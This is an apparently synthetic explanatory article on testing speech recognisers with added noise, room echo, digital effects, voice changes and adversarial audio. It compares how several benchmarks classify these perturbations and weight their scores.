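# Perturbations for testing speech recognition: corruptions, digital effects, speaker differences and adversarial attacks

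## Speech recognition, word errors and perturbed recordings

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. It captions videos, takes dictation and passes spoken commands to phones and appliances, often in conditions that make speech harder to transcribe, such as traffic noise, an echoing room, a poor microphone or an accent that was rare in the software's training data. Researchers test a recogniser's robustness by altering a recording in a way that should not change the correct transcript, then counting how many more words the recogniser gets wrong. These alterations, or perturbations, include street noise, echo, digital effects, changes of voice and signals that an attacker computes to cause errors. Shah, Solans Noguero and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, gathered all of these into one benchmark, which they revised for publication in 2025.

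Good recognisers now make few mistakes on recordings that haven't been deliberately altered. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems, and in March 2026 the best of them averaged about 5.5 word errors per hundred words across eight English test sets.

### From air pressure to text

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, and a converter measures that signal at regular intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. The converter needs at least two samples per cycle to register a wave, one for the positive half and one for the negative, so a recording holds no frequencies above half its sampling rate. Telephone lines carry only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, so 8,000 samples a second are enough. Microphone speech often has 16,000, as the textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* explains. The converter also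 rounds each sample to an integer, commonly between −32,768 and 32,767. At 16,000 samples a second, the audio of a ten-second utterance (one recorded stretch of speech with its correct transcript) is a list of 160,000 numbers, and every perturbation changes that list.

Most recognisers cut the recording into overlapping frames, typically a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds, and measure the energy of each frame in 80 or 128 frequency bands. Some models, such as HuBERT, learn this step from the raw samples instead. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) puts the average word in conversation at about 250 milliseconds, or 25 frames. The recogniser therefore has to map a long sequence of frames to a much shorter sequence of letters, and nothing in the audio marks which frames belong to which letter.

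A neural network called the encoder first converts the frames into vectors that represent the sound at each moment in its context. Three designs for getting from these vectors to text are common, and Li (2021), in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, sets them side by side:

- Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gives every frame one label, either a letter or a special blank, then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that d, i, i, n, blank, n, e, r, r becomes "dinner". It treats the labels as independent of one another once the audio is given.
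- An attention-based encoder-decoder writes the text one token (a letter or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes the probability of each token from the whole recording and from the tokens already written.
- A recurrent neural network transducer (RNN transducer, or RNN-T) also uses the tokens already written, but only the audio up to the current frame, so it can transcribe while the speaker is still talking.

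A speech recogniser's design affects how a perturbation changes its output. In an encoder-decoder or a transducer, each predicted word becomes part of the input for later words, so one error can lead to others. This dependence can also help, because a model that has learnt which words tend to follow others may recover a word that noise has covered. CTC alone doesn't learn these word patterns, and Jurafsky and Martin consider it essential to add a separate language model.

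All three designs are in current use. The leaderboard by Srivastav and colleagues includes 32 open encoder-decoder models with an ordinary transformer decoder, 26 open models with CTC and 8 with a transducer. Another 12 use a large language model, already trained on text, as the decoder. (Models that combine two designs count twice.) Encoder-decoders, with either kind of decoder, are the most accurate. The best CTC model ranks 34th, but it processes 2,730 seconds of audio per second of computing, compared with 525 for the top-ranked model.

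### Counting word errors

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). To compute it, a program lines up the recogniser's output with the correct transcript using as few edits as possible, counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript:

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose a person says "turn the lights off" and the recogniser returns "turn the light is off".

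| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | turn | the | lights | – | off |
| Output | turn | the | light | is | off |
| Error | | | substitution | insertion | |

That makes two errors against four correct words, a WER of 50%.

Insertions increase the numerator of the WER but not the denominator, so the score has no upper limit. If the speaker says "call home" and the output is "please call her when she gets home", both spoken words are correct but five others have been inserted, so the WER is 5/2, or 250%. A recogniser that returned nothing would score 100%, because every word would count as deleted, so any WER above 100% is worse than the score for an empty transcript.

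Shah and colleagues calculate WER for a whole test set in the usual way, dividing the total number of errors by the total number of words in the correct transcripts. This gives long utterances more weight. If a recogniser makes one error in a twenty-word sentence and gets both words of a two-word command wrong, the pooled WER is 3/22, about 14%, while the average of the two separate rates is 52.5%. A recogniser could therefore fail on most short commands and still have a low pooled WER.

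WER also depends on how the text is processed before errors are counted. Shah and colleagues remove punctuation and capitals. The leaderboard also standardises numbers and spelling and removes fillers such as "um", so small differences between WERs from different benchmarks may come from the text processing and not from the models. WER also counts a missing "of" the same as a missing "Tuesday". Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like a measure that gave more weight to important words, but have struggled to agree on one that suits every use.

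A raw WER on noisy speech mixes two things, how good the recogniser was to begin with and how much the noise hurt it. WER degradation (WERD) separates them by subtraction:

WERD = WER on perturbed or difficult speech − WER on clean speech

Among the English models in the first version of Speech Robust Bench, clean WER ranged from 1.8% for a large wav2vec 2.0 model to 17.7% for the older DeepSpeech. If noise raised the first to 11.8% and the second to 25.7%, DeepSpeech would have the smaller WERD, 8 points against 10, but would still make more than twice as many errors. WERD measures a perturbation's effect, but a user choosing a recogniser also needs the WER. The revised benchmark also reports normalised WERD, which is WERD divided by an estimate of how much the perturbation degrades the audio.

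### How strong an addition is

Many perturbations consist of something added to the speech, and a fair comparison needs a measure of how much. Write x for the list of speech samples and δ for the list of numbers added to it. The length, or norm, of such a list, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels, is

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

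Solving for the size of the added signal gives ‖δ‖ = 10^(−SNR/20) × ‖x‖. Shah and colleagues use this formula to set the size limit for their attacks on single recordings.

| SNR | Size of δ relative to x | Power of δ relative to x |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |
| 20 dB | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 0 dB | 1 | 1 |

A higher SNR means a weaker added signal, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. If the speech has a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 3,000 on the 16-bit scale, the added signal has a typical amplitude of 30 at 40 dB, 300 at 20 dB and 3,000 at 0 dB, where it is as strong as the speech.

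The SNR is a single figure for the whole recording, so it doesn't show where the perturbation's energy is concentrated. A faint hiss through ten seconds of speech and a click lasting a tenth of a second can have the same norm, but the click's amplitude is then ten times larger. The two might be very different to a listener and to a recogniser. Some perturbations have no useful SNR. Speeding up a recording, for example, changes the number of samples, so there is no δ to measure against the original, and the experimenter has to describe the change by its setting, such as "1.5 times faster".

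### Random draws and searches for the worst

These tests change the recording at test time, keep the model's parameters fixed, and score the output against the original transcript. Separately, developers use the same tools to add noise to training data and make models more robust. This affects test results because a model has an advantage when the test uses a type of noise it was trained on.

One of two ways to choose δ is to draw it at random, without using any information about the model. The tester generates white noise, or picks a recording of a street or an office from a collection, then scales it to the chosen SNR and adds it to the speech. Repeating the draw shows how much the result depends on chance. For this purpose, Shah and colleagues drew 30 samples of white noise and 30 environmental recordings for each utterance in the first version of their benchmark. The average WER over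 such draws estimates how well the recogniser would perform in conditions like those in the collection.

The other way is to search. The attacker fixes a size limit ε and looks for the δ within it that does the most harm:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct transcript and L is the loss, the measure of error that the developers minimised by adjusting the model during training (for a CTC model, the CTC loss). The attacker keeps the model fixed and changes the audio to increase the loss.

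Geometry shows why a search can succeed with a perturbation so weak that random noise of the same strength would have no effect. The ten-second recording can be treated as a point in a space of 160,000 dimensions. Suppose the loss rises fastest along one direction. A search can put the perturbation's entire length along that direction. White noise of the same length spreads over all the dimensions, and its component along any one direction is typically 1/√160,000, or 1/400, of its length. If the changes are small enough for the loss to respond in proportion, the noise would have to be about 52 dB stronger to raise the loss by the same amount. Real recognisers are not linear, and loud noise does its damage mostly by covering the speech, so 52 dB is not a prediction for any actual model. But the calculation illustrates why a recogniser's results with random noise at 40 dB are a poor guide to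 its results with a searched perturbation at 40 dB.

Random draws give an estimate of typical harm that is only as good as the match between the collection and the real surroundings. A search for a damaging δ gives a lower bound on the worst harm possible within the limit. If the search finds nothing, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor.

How well an attacker can search for an effective perturbation depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each audio sample to increase the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradient, and can typically only submit recordings and observe the model's output.

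Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong transcript, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong transcript chosen by the attacker. WER measures the success of untargeted attacks much better than that of targeted ones. For example, if an attacker wants "turn the lights off" to be transcribed as "turn the lights on", the WER is only 25% when the attack fully succeeds.

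### Why tests start from clean speech

Shah and colleagues recommend clean, high-quality audio with accurate transcripts, because faults already in the recordings would confound the scores. For example, if a recording already contains hiss at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, adding unrelated noise at a nominal 20 dB gives a true ratio of about 17 dB, because the two noise powers add. The problem is worse when the added noise is at 40 dB, since the existing hiss then has ten times the amplitude of the noise being tested. Shah and colleagues also criticize earlier studies that simply ran models on several naturally noisy collections. Those studies did not control which disturbances the recordings contained, so a bad score could not be traced to any one of them.

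Tests in English usually start with LibriSpeech, a collection of over 1,000 hours of audiobook readings by volunteers. Its "test-clean" portion has 2,620 utterances (5.4 hours) from 20 men and 20 women. According to Jurafsky and Martin, LibriSpeech's speakers were divided roughly in half by the WER of an existing recogniser on their recordings, with the lower-error half labelled "clean" and the rest "other". The clean half has better recording quality and accents closer to US English. A WERD that uses test-clean as its baseline therefore measures the drop in performance from speech that was easy for an earlier recogniser.

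LibriSpeech also consists of people reading aloud, who tend to speak more slowly and clearly than people in conversation, and adding noise to the recordings does not change how they speak. Jurafsky and Martin list rough error rates for good systems of 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on LibriSpeech's clean portion, 2.6% on its "other" portion, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The dinner parties differ from the audiobooks in noise, echo, distance, overlapping voices and manner of speaking, so the 24-point gap cannot be attributed to any one of these. Controlled perturbations of clean LibriSpeech recordings can isolate one cause at a time, but only for read speech.

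## How benchmarks sort perturbations into kinds

Benchmarks sort perturbations into groups so that testers can trace a bad result to a particular weakness. The grouping also affects how much each test counts towards a recogniser's overall score. The main precedent for Speech Robust Bench comes from image recognition.

### Damaged photographs and spoken digits

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and corrupted each one in 15 ways at five levels of severity. This gives 75 corruptions and 3.75 million test images. The 15 types fall into four groups:

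- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on these corruptions, so that a better score would indicate general robustness. They also excluded worst-case adversarial perturbations from the benchmark.

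Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average would mostly reflect the hard ones. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) describes how the benchmark corrects for this. For each corruption, the tester averages the model's error over the five severity levels and divides it by the average error of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on the same images. Suppose fog makes a model mislabel 40% of images and AlexNet 80%, while JPEG compression makes them mislabel 10% and 20%. Both ratios are 0.5, so the two corruptions count equally. Normalised WERD in Speech Robust Bench also adjusts for difficulty, but without a reference model.

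The four image groups are defined by different criteria. "Weather" names a cause, "blur" describes how the picture looks, and "digital" refers to the processing of the file. Fog lowers the contrast of a photograph, but the benchmark puts fog under weather and contrast under digital. Classifications of speech perturbations overlap in the same way.

Speech researchers were running controlled noise tests by 2000, when Hans-Günter Hirsch and David Pearce published the Aurora framework. Its best-known task, Aurora 2, adds noise digitally to clean recordings of spoken digits, while Aurora 3 uses digits spoken in real cars. In *Evaluation of SPLICE*, Droppo and Deng (2002) tested a noise-removal method on both tasks and kept the recogniser the same, so any gain in accuracy had to come from the method. Techniques that did well on one task generally did well on the other, which supported using simulated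 noise.

Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, object that noise added after recording misses the Lombard effect, the way people change their speech in loud surroundings. The digit tasks also had a vocabulary of only 10 or 11 words. Shah and colleagues consider the data in the early, more varied benchmarks too simple for modern recognisers. A similar problem arose with images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), a precursor of the ImageNet benchmark, found that results on images of 32 × 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones.

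A later Aurora test used sentences from the Wall Street Journal and had a much larger vocabulary. The Institute for Signal and Information Processing, which supplied its baseline recogniser, listed five sources of error that the test would measure: added noise (street traffic, train stations, cars, babble, restaurants and airports), a drop in sampling rate from 16,000 to 8,000 samples a second, a change of microphone, data compression, and a mismatch between training and test data. The last depends on the recogniser's training and isn't a property of the recording.

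### The tree of March 2024

After Aurora, most robustness tests for speech specialised in one or a few problems, such as echo, overlapping speakers, background noise or accents, and few included digital effects or attacks. The first version of Speech Robust Bench, posted in March 2024, arranges its perturbations in a tree:

- Non-adversarial perturbations
  - Common corruptions, such as white noise, environmental noise and room echo
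  - Semantically irrelevant perturbations, meaning digital effects such as a change of pitch or tempo
  - Speaker attributes, meaning a change of voice or accent while the words stay the same
- Adversarial perturbations
  - Specific perturbations, which an attacker computes for one utterance and one model
  - General perturbations, which are agnostic to the utterance, to the model, or to both

The tree groups perturbations by several criteria. Common corruptions form a group because surroundings and equipment cause them. Semantically irrelevant perturbations form another because listeners can ignore them and still understand the words. Speaker attributes are grouped together because they all change the apparent speaker. The adversarial branch is based on intent, and its split into specific and general depends on what the attacker has to know in advance.

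One sound can fit several of these descriptions. Hiss from a cheap microphone comes from equipment, but a listener can also ignore it. An accent, like a change of pitch, leaves the words intact. A tester placing a new perturbation therefore has to decide which principle takes priority, because the tree doesn't rank them. The tree also has no branch for what people say or how they say it, which leaves out one-word commands, unfinished sentences and switches between languages.

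The word "general" covers three kinds of attack. An utterance-agnostic attack reuses one signal on many recordings but may work only on the model for which the attacker computed it. This suits somebody who hides a signal in a room's background sound, since they can't know what people will say there but may have a copy of the recogniser. A model-agnostic attack works on several models but can be tied to one recording. Somebody who uploads a doctored video could use one, because they have the whole recording but may not know which recogniser will caption it. An attack can also be agnostic to both utterance and model.

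In the first version, Shah and colleagues tested only the utterance-agnostic kind of general attack, in which one signal has to work on many recordings. A large wav2vec 2.0 model with an extra stage of training on its own transcripts resisted this general attack well and the specific one badly. Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, was about equally susceptible to both. Shah and colleagues concluded that the wav2vec 2.0 model may be the better choice against black-box attackers or grey-box attackers, who have partial knowledge of the model. But the utterance-agnostic attack uses the target model's own gradients, and only the future recordings are unknown to the attacker. The experiment doesn't cover attacks computed for a single recording on another model, and a model that resists the utterance-agnostic attack can still fail against those.

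### Two revisions and 45 more perturbations

Over two revisions the benchmark grew from 69 perturbations to 114. The original 69 were 17 kinds at four severity levels each, plus voice conversion, which has no levels. The version published at ICLR 2025 gives settings for 24 kinds at four levels, or 96 perturbations. One of those kinds, environmental noise, comes from four collections of recordings, and counting each collection separately adds another 12, about a quarter of the increase. Accented speech, synthesised speech and four sets of recordings from dinner parties and meetings bring the total to 114.

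The final version drops the two-way split at the top of the tree and has six categories:

| Category | Contents |
|---|---|
| Clean speech | audiobooks and TED talks, used as a baseline and as raw material |
| Social gatherings | dinner parties and meetings, with near and distant microphones |
| Speech variations | recorded accents and synthesised speech |
| Environmental effects | environmental noise and room acoustics |
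| Digital augmentations | audio processing, special effects and white noise |
| Adversarial attacks | utterance-specific and utterance-agnostic attacks |

White noise was classed as a common corruption in March 2024, an environmental effect in the first revision and a digital augmentation in the final text. It can be grouped with environmental effects because electronic equipment produces a similar hiss, or with digital ones because the noise in the test comes from a random number generator. Its category is still slightly unclear in the final paper, where the table of settings lists white noise directly above environmental noise, music and crosstalk, and the results table gives it a separate column.

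That column affects the overall ranking. Shah and colleagues' published figure for average robustness over the non-adversarial tests is the plain mean of nine columns. White noise has one column to itself and eleven special effects share another, so white noise counts eleven times as much as a rise in pitch, which is one of those effects. Apart from clean speech and attacks, the final text has four categories. If each counted for a quarter, with equal weights for the columns inside it, two of the three best English models would change places.

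| Model | Published average over nine columns | Average over four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 13.0 | 13.9 |
| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Whisper medium | 15.4 | 15.9 |

The scores are normalised WER degradations, so lower is better. Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia, beats the medium Whisper model when the perturbations are sorted into nine groups and loses to it when they are sorted into four. The gaps are small. Neither grouping's weights are wrong, but they don't reflect how often users meet each condition, so a close ranking on the overall average is weak evidence of which model would make fewer errors in a particular product.

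Accent changed both its place in the classification and its source. In the March 2024 version, it came from synthesised voices that imitated accented speakers. The final version uses 640 recordings of people with accents other than American from Common Voice, a collection of speech from volunteers, and keeps synthesised speech as a separate test. The accents are now real, but the comparison is looser. A synthesised voice can read the same sentences as the clean recording, while the accented volunteers read other sentences, and their error rate is compared with the one on LibriSpeech. Some of the difference may come from the text or the recording rather than the accent. Recorded accents also aren't strictly perturbations, because nobody has altered the audio. The final abstract avoids this problem by counting 114 "scenarios", although the introduction still refers to 114 perturbations.

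The last change replaced "general" with "utterance-agnostic". The new name matches the experiment, in which an attacker computes one signal on a set of development recordings and adds it to the test recordings. Shah and colleagues now describe both of their attacks as white-box. The benchmark now has no category for attacks on a model the attacker hasn't seen, although the paper notes that adversarial perturbations can carry over between models. The benchmark also doesn't separate targeted attacks from untargeted ones.

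Shah and colleagues released most of the altered recordings for download, but not the adversarial attacks, because testers have to compute those again for each model. Two laboratories testing different recognisers can use identical files for street noise, but if they run the same attack, they share a procedure and a limit on the size of the perturbation, and each model receives different audio.

### Where, who, what, and what for

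Other groups sort the difficulties of speech recognition by the circumstances in which people use it. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, introduced WildASR in March 2026, a benchmark in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean with three divisions:

- Where: echo, distance from the microphone, telephone codecs, bursts of noise between stretches of speech, and clipping (the flattening of loud peaks)
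- Who: children, older adults and people with accents
- What: very short utterances, incomplete audio and switches between languages

Tay and colleagues group conditions by cause, which can be the surroundings ("where"), the speaker ("who") or the language. This is tidier than the tree in Speech Robust Bench because conditions from different groups can be combined, as when a child ("who") speaks over a telephone ("where"). Tay and colleagues start only from recordings of real people, because synthesised speech tends to lack hesitations and unsteady articulation, and then alter the recordings digitally for the "where" tests. The incomplete recordings aren't perturbations in the usual sense, because cutting a sentence short changes the correct transcript. They test whether the recogniser invents the missing words.

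Tay and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out overlapping speakers and the faults of live streaming. Their "where" group also lacks ordinary background noise during speech, and adversarial attacks fit none of the groups. They don't sort conditions by what listeners can ignore, but they did check that people can cope with them. Annotators had a 4.7% error rate on a sample from the benchmark.

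Conditions with a common cause don't necessarily raise the WER by similar amounts. Averaged over seven recognisers, the bursts of noise raised the WER on conversational English by 67.7 percentage points, while G.711, a standard codec for landline and internet calls, raised it by 0.6. On English sentences read aloud, the codec did more harm, raising the WER by 6.3 points compared with 2.5 for the noise bursts. A single "where" score would hide these differences, and it would depend on the mix of conditions and recordings that the benchmark's designers chose.

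*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, July 2026), a wider benchmark of voice systems, covers four conditions for speech recognition: emotion, accent, background audio and conversation with several speakers. Neither WildASR nor Speech Robust Bench includes emotion, which is a plausible source of errors because an angry or frightened person may speak differently from someone reading an audiobook. Its speech recognition conditions leave out digital effects, codecs and attacks. The benchmark includes synthesised speech, but in a separate task where a system has to tell it from human speech.

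Ayllon and colleagues also group the same accents in three ways: native, second-language and foreign English; native and non-native; and standard American and everything else. A speaker from Scotland would count as native in the first two groupings and as non-standard in the third. Regrouping the accents can therefore widen or narrow the gap between groups, even when nothing else changes.

The taxonomy of Aksënova and colleagues, who work at Google, starts from the product. Its "horizontals" are uses, divided by the number of speakers, by whether the speech is spontaneous or prepared, and by whether it is meant for a person or a device:

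- dictation
- voice search and control
- voicemails, speeches and audiobooks
- conversations and meetings
- podcasts, films and television

The "verticals" are technical challenges that can occur in any of these uses: unusual vocabulary, fast or slow speech, the acoustic environment and the encoding format. The plan adds speaker characteristics to both, including regional dialect, social dialect, native language, age, gender and speech impairments. Aksënova and colleagues planned what test data to collect but did not build the benchmark. Covering every combination would take a great deal of labelled speech, and they warn that some combinations of speaker characteristics would have too few samples for solid statistics.

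Their scheme offers a principled way to set weights. If 2% of the test recordings come from non-native speakers but 15% of a product's users are non-native, the error rate for those recordings should receive 15% of the weight. The categories of Speech Robust Bench can't be weighted this way, because nobody knows how often an average user encounters a chorus effect or an adversarial attack. Aksënova and colleagues mention attacks only briefly, in a discussion of recognisers that invent text. They would like benchmarks to measure robustness to attacks but consider the methods unsettled.

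### Six perturbations in five schemes

Six examples illustrate the differences. The first is babble, many people talking at once, at an SNR of 10 dB. The second is a telephone codec that reduces the audio to 8,000 samples a second and rounds the samples more coarsely. The other four are a sentence synthesised in a cloned voice, a recording raised by one octave, an attack computed for one recording on one model, and a universal attack that reuses one signal on many recordings. In the table, a dash means the scheme has no suitable category, and "not tested" means a category fits but the benchmark contains no such test.

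| Perturbation | Speech Robust Bench, March 2024 | Speech Robust Bench, ICLR 2025 | WildASR | RW-Voice-EQ Bench | Use-case taxonomy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babble at 10 dB | common corruption | environmental effect | where (not tested) | background audio or conversation | acoustic environment |
| Telephone codec | common corruption (not tested) | digital augmentation (not tested) | where | – | encoding format |
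| Cloned voice | speaker attribute | speech variation | excluded | separate detection task | – |
| Pitch up one octave | semantically irrelevant | digital augmentation | – | – | – |
| Attack on one recording | specific | utterance-specific | – | – | mentioned under invented text |
| Universal attack | general | utterance-agnostic | – | – | mentioned under invented text |

The schemes agree most on babble, because all of them allow it to be traced to a cause in the surroundings. But RW-Voice-EQ Bench lists crowd chatter as background noise and competing talkers as part of conversation, and babble is somewhere between the two. The boundary affects how a developer would respond to a bad score, because a recogniser that performs poorly in any kind of noise needs different changes from one that transcribes the wrong person.

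WildASR classifies telephone codecs under "where" because they are part of the channel through which speech arrives. Speech Robust Bench has no codec test, but it includes two operations that are part of one. It lowers the sampling rate, by half at the second severity level, and removes frequencies above 4,000 Hz. It groups both with tremolo and chorus as digital augmentations, so a developer of telephone software would learn little about telephone speech from the category average alone.

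Researchers disagree most about cloned voices. In March 2024, Shah and colleagues used them to test accents. In the final version of their benchmark, they use them to test synthesised speech itself, partly because such speech is becoming common. Tay and colleagues exclude synthesised speech from WildASR as unrepresentative of people. Aksënova and colleagues allow it for making test sets, for instance to check how a recogniser handles particular phrases, but their speaker groups describe human populations, which don't include cloned voices. These positions are compatible if the tests have different purposes. Somebody who captions videos with synthetic narrators needs to test on synthesised speech, but somebody who wants to know how well a recogniser understands children should not rely on it.

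Raising the pitch by an octave doubles every frequency in the voice. Speech Robust Bench treats this as an effect that listeners can ignore. Aksënova and colleagues suggest sorting speakers by pitch when their age and gender are unknown. An analyst who did this with altered audio would put a deep-voiced man whose voice had been raised an octave among the high voices. Aksënova and colleagues also note that customers of paid transcription services sometimes speed up their recordings to lower the bill, which can raise the pitch. Such a recording would come under speed in their taxonomy, because the customer sped it up, but under special effects in Speech Robust Bench.

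Only Speech Robust Bench has categories for the two attacks. This is partly because WildASR and RW-Voice-EQ Bench give every recogniser the same fixed recordings, which can't include an attack that depends on the recogniser. A designer could store a universal attack as an audio file and play it to every model, but it would be a white-box attack only on the model used to compute it.

Classifying by cause and classifying by intent can also give different results for a universal attack. If someone plays the attack signal quietly through a loudspeaker while another person dictates a message, the microphone picks up speech with a competing sound behind it, which fits the description of background audio in RW-Voice-EQ Bench. Speech Robust Bench would classify it as an attack because somebody searched for that particular sound to cause errors.

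## Controlled tests with background noise and room echo

Outside a studio, a microphone picks up background noise and echoes from the walls along with the speech. A tester can add both to a clean recording with simple arithmetic. The words stay the same, so any extra errors come from the noise or the echo.

### Mixing noise at a chosen strength

Let n be a noise recording as long as the speech x, and let g be the factor by which the tester multiplies the noise before adding it. The added signal is then g × n. Putting this into the formula for the signal-to-noise ratio and solving for g gives

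g = 10^(−SNR/20) × ‖x‖ / ‖n‖

Suppose the speech has a typical amplitude of 3,000 and the noise 1,500. An SNR of 10 dB requires a noise amplitude of about 950, so g is 0.63. An SNR of −10 dB requires about 9,500, so g is 6.3, and the noise then has ten times the power of the speech.

Noise recordings rarely have the right length, so Shah and colleagues trim the long ones and repeat the short ones. The formula averages over the whole recording, so pauses make it understate the signal-to-noise ratio during speech. If half of an utterance is silence, the speech is 3 dB stronger than its average while the person is talking, and a nominal 10 dB is really 13 dB.

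Two noises at the same SNR can mask very different parts of the speech. White noise has equal power at every frequency, but speech has most of its energy in the low-frequency vowels, so white noise masks weak, high-pitched consonants such as "s" and "f" first. Traffic rumble is mostly low-frequency and leaves those consonants easier to hear. Many everyday sounds are brief. A dog bark can mask just one word, while steady rain affects every word. Music concentrates its energy in narrow bands around each note, with gaps between them. Crosstalk, or another person's speech, occupies the same frequencies as the speech under test and also contains words, so a recogniser can transcribe the wrong person.

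Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, measured this masking directly by calculating the "glimpse proportion", the share of the speech that remains locally audible through the noise, for different noises and SNRs. If hardly any speech is audible, a recogniser's failure reflects the recording more than the model. They tested Whisper, QuartzNet and Conformer models on English, Italian and German with white noise and with recordings of an office, a café and traffic. Larger models were generally more robust. The models were also more stable in Italian and German than in English, which Katkov and colleagues tentatively attributed to more regular spelling. The experiment can't confirm that, because the speakers and sentences also differ between the languages. The speech came from Common Voice, whose volunteers record themselves on their own equipment, so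 some recordings probably already contained noise.

The café and traffic noises were real, but the people speaking couldn't hear them, so the test doesn't capture the Lombard effect. Bořil and Hansen (2010) note in *Unsupervised Equalization of Lombard Effect for Speech Recognition in Noisy Adverse Environments* that this effect severely reduces the accuracy of recognisers trained on ordinary speech.

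### Simulating a room

If someone claps once in a room, a microphone picks up the clap, then a few distinct reflections, then a dense fading tail. A room impulse response (RIR) is this recording for an idealised click, and it describes the path from one position in the room to another. Each sample of speech acts as a tiny click of its own and sets off a scaled copy of the whole response. Adding up all the copies gives the speech as it would sound in the room. This operation is convolution:

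y[n] = Σₖ h[k] × x[n − k]

Here x is the clean speech, h the RIR and y the result. A real RIR has thousands of entries, but if it had only a direct sound of strength 1 and one reflection of strength 0.5 arriving 160 samples later, the formula would reduce to y[n] = x[n] + 0.5 × x[n − 160]. At 16,000 samples a second, that is a single echo after 10 milliseconds.

Testers can measure a room impulse response in a real room or compute one. The image-source method computes it by treating each wall as a mirror. A reflection reaches the microphone as if it came from a mirror image of the speaker behind the wall, and reflections off several walls correspond to images of images. The distance from each image to the microphone determines the reflection's delay and how much it weakens, and each bounce weakens it a little more. Suppose the speaker is 2 metres from the microphone and one image is 6 metres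 away. The reflection travels 4 metres further than the direct sound, so it arrives about 12 milliseconds later. Ignoring absorption by the wall, its amplitude is a third of the direct sound's.

Reverberation time, or RT60, is the time sound in a room takes to fade by 60 dB. *RIR-Mega-Speech* (Goswami, 2026) estimates it by adding up the energy that remains in the room impulse response (RIR) after each moment, fitting a straight line to the resulting curve between −5 and −35 dB, and extending that line to −60 dB. Over 250 milliseconds, about the length of an average word, a vowel fades by 30 dB if the RT60 is 0.5 seconds, but by only 11 dB if it is 1.33 seconds. In the second case, the lingering vowel can mask a quiet consonant in the next word.

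RT60 doesn't reflect how close the speaker is. The direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) does, by comparing the energy that travels straight to the microphone with the energy that arrives by reflection:

DRR = 10 log₁₀(direct energy in the RIR / remaining energy in the RIR)

The direct sound loses 6 dB each time the distance from the speaker doubles, while the reflected sound stays roughly as strong anywhere in the room. Moving a microphone from 4 to 16 metres away therefore lowers the DRR by about 12 dB and leaves the RT60 unchanged. The DRR also depends on which sound is counted as direct. Goswami uses a window of 2.5 milliseconds around the first arrival, while some researchers include reflections up to 50 milliseconds later, which gives a higher ratio for the same room.

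### Noise and rooms in Speech Robust Bench

The levels in Speech Robust Bench changed between versions, so "severity 4" in one version is a different test from "severity 4" in another.

| Version | SNR of the noise | Severity of the rooms |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10, 5, 1 and −10 dB | average measured SNR of 2.66, −1.48, −2.82 and −4.10 dB |
| 2025, table of settings | from 30 down to 0 dB | RT60 from 0.27 to 1.33 seconds |
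| 2025, main text | between 10 and 40 dB | – |

At the hardest 2024 level, the noise has ten times the power of the speech. At the hardest level in the 2025 table, the two have equal power, but the main text of the 2025 paper implies a hardest level of 10 dB, where the noise has a tenth of the power of the speech. A laboratory that followed the text instead of the table would run a much easier test.

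Grading rooms by RT60 instead of SNR was an improvement, because RT60 describes the room itself. In 2024, Shah and colleagues applied 6,000 simulated RIRs to clean recordings, measured an SNR for each, and divided the RIRs into levels by rank. The mildest 1% became level 1, and most of the rest fell into three groups of about a third each. But SNR is a poor measure of echo. If the difference from the clean recording counts as noise, a delay that a listener wouldn't notice can give an SNR of about −3 dB.

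The results below come from the later version and use LibriSpeech audiobooks. The last three columns show normalised WER degradation averaged over the severity levels, where lower is better. All these recognisers predate 2025, so the table compares earlier designs and can't be used to judge current products.

| Model | Clean WER (%) | Environmental noise | White noise | Room acoustics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
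| Parakeet RNN-T, 1.1 billion parameters | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Canary, 1 billion parameters | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 1.8 | 9.2 | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| HuBERT large | 2.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 15.0 |
| Whisper large | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Whisper tiny | 8.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| DeepSpeech | 15.1 | 26.2 | 28.9 | 46.2 |

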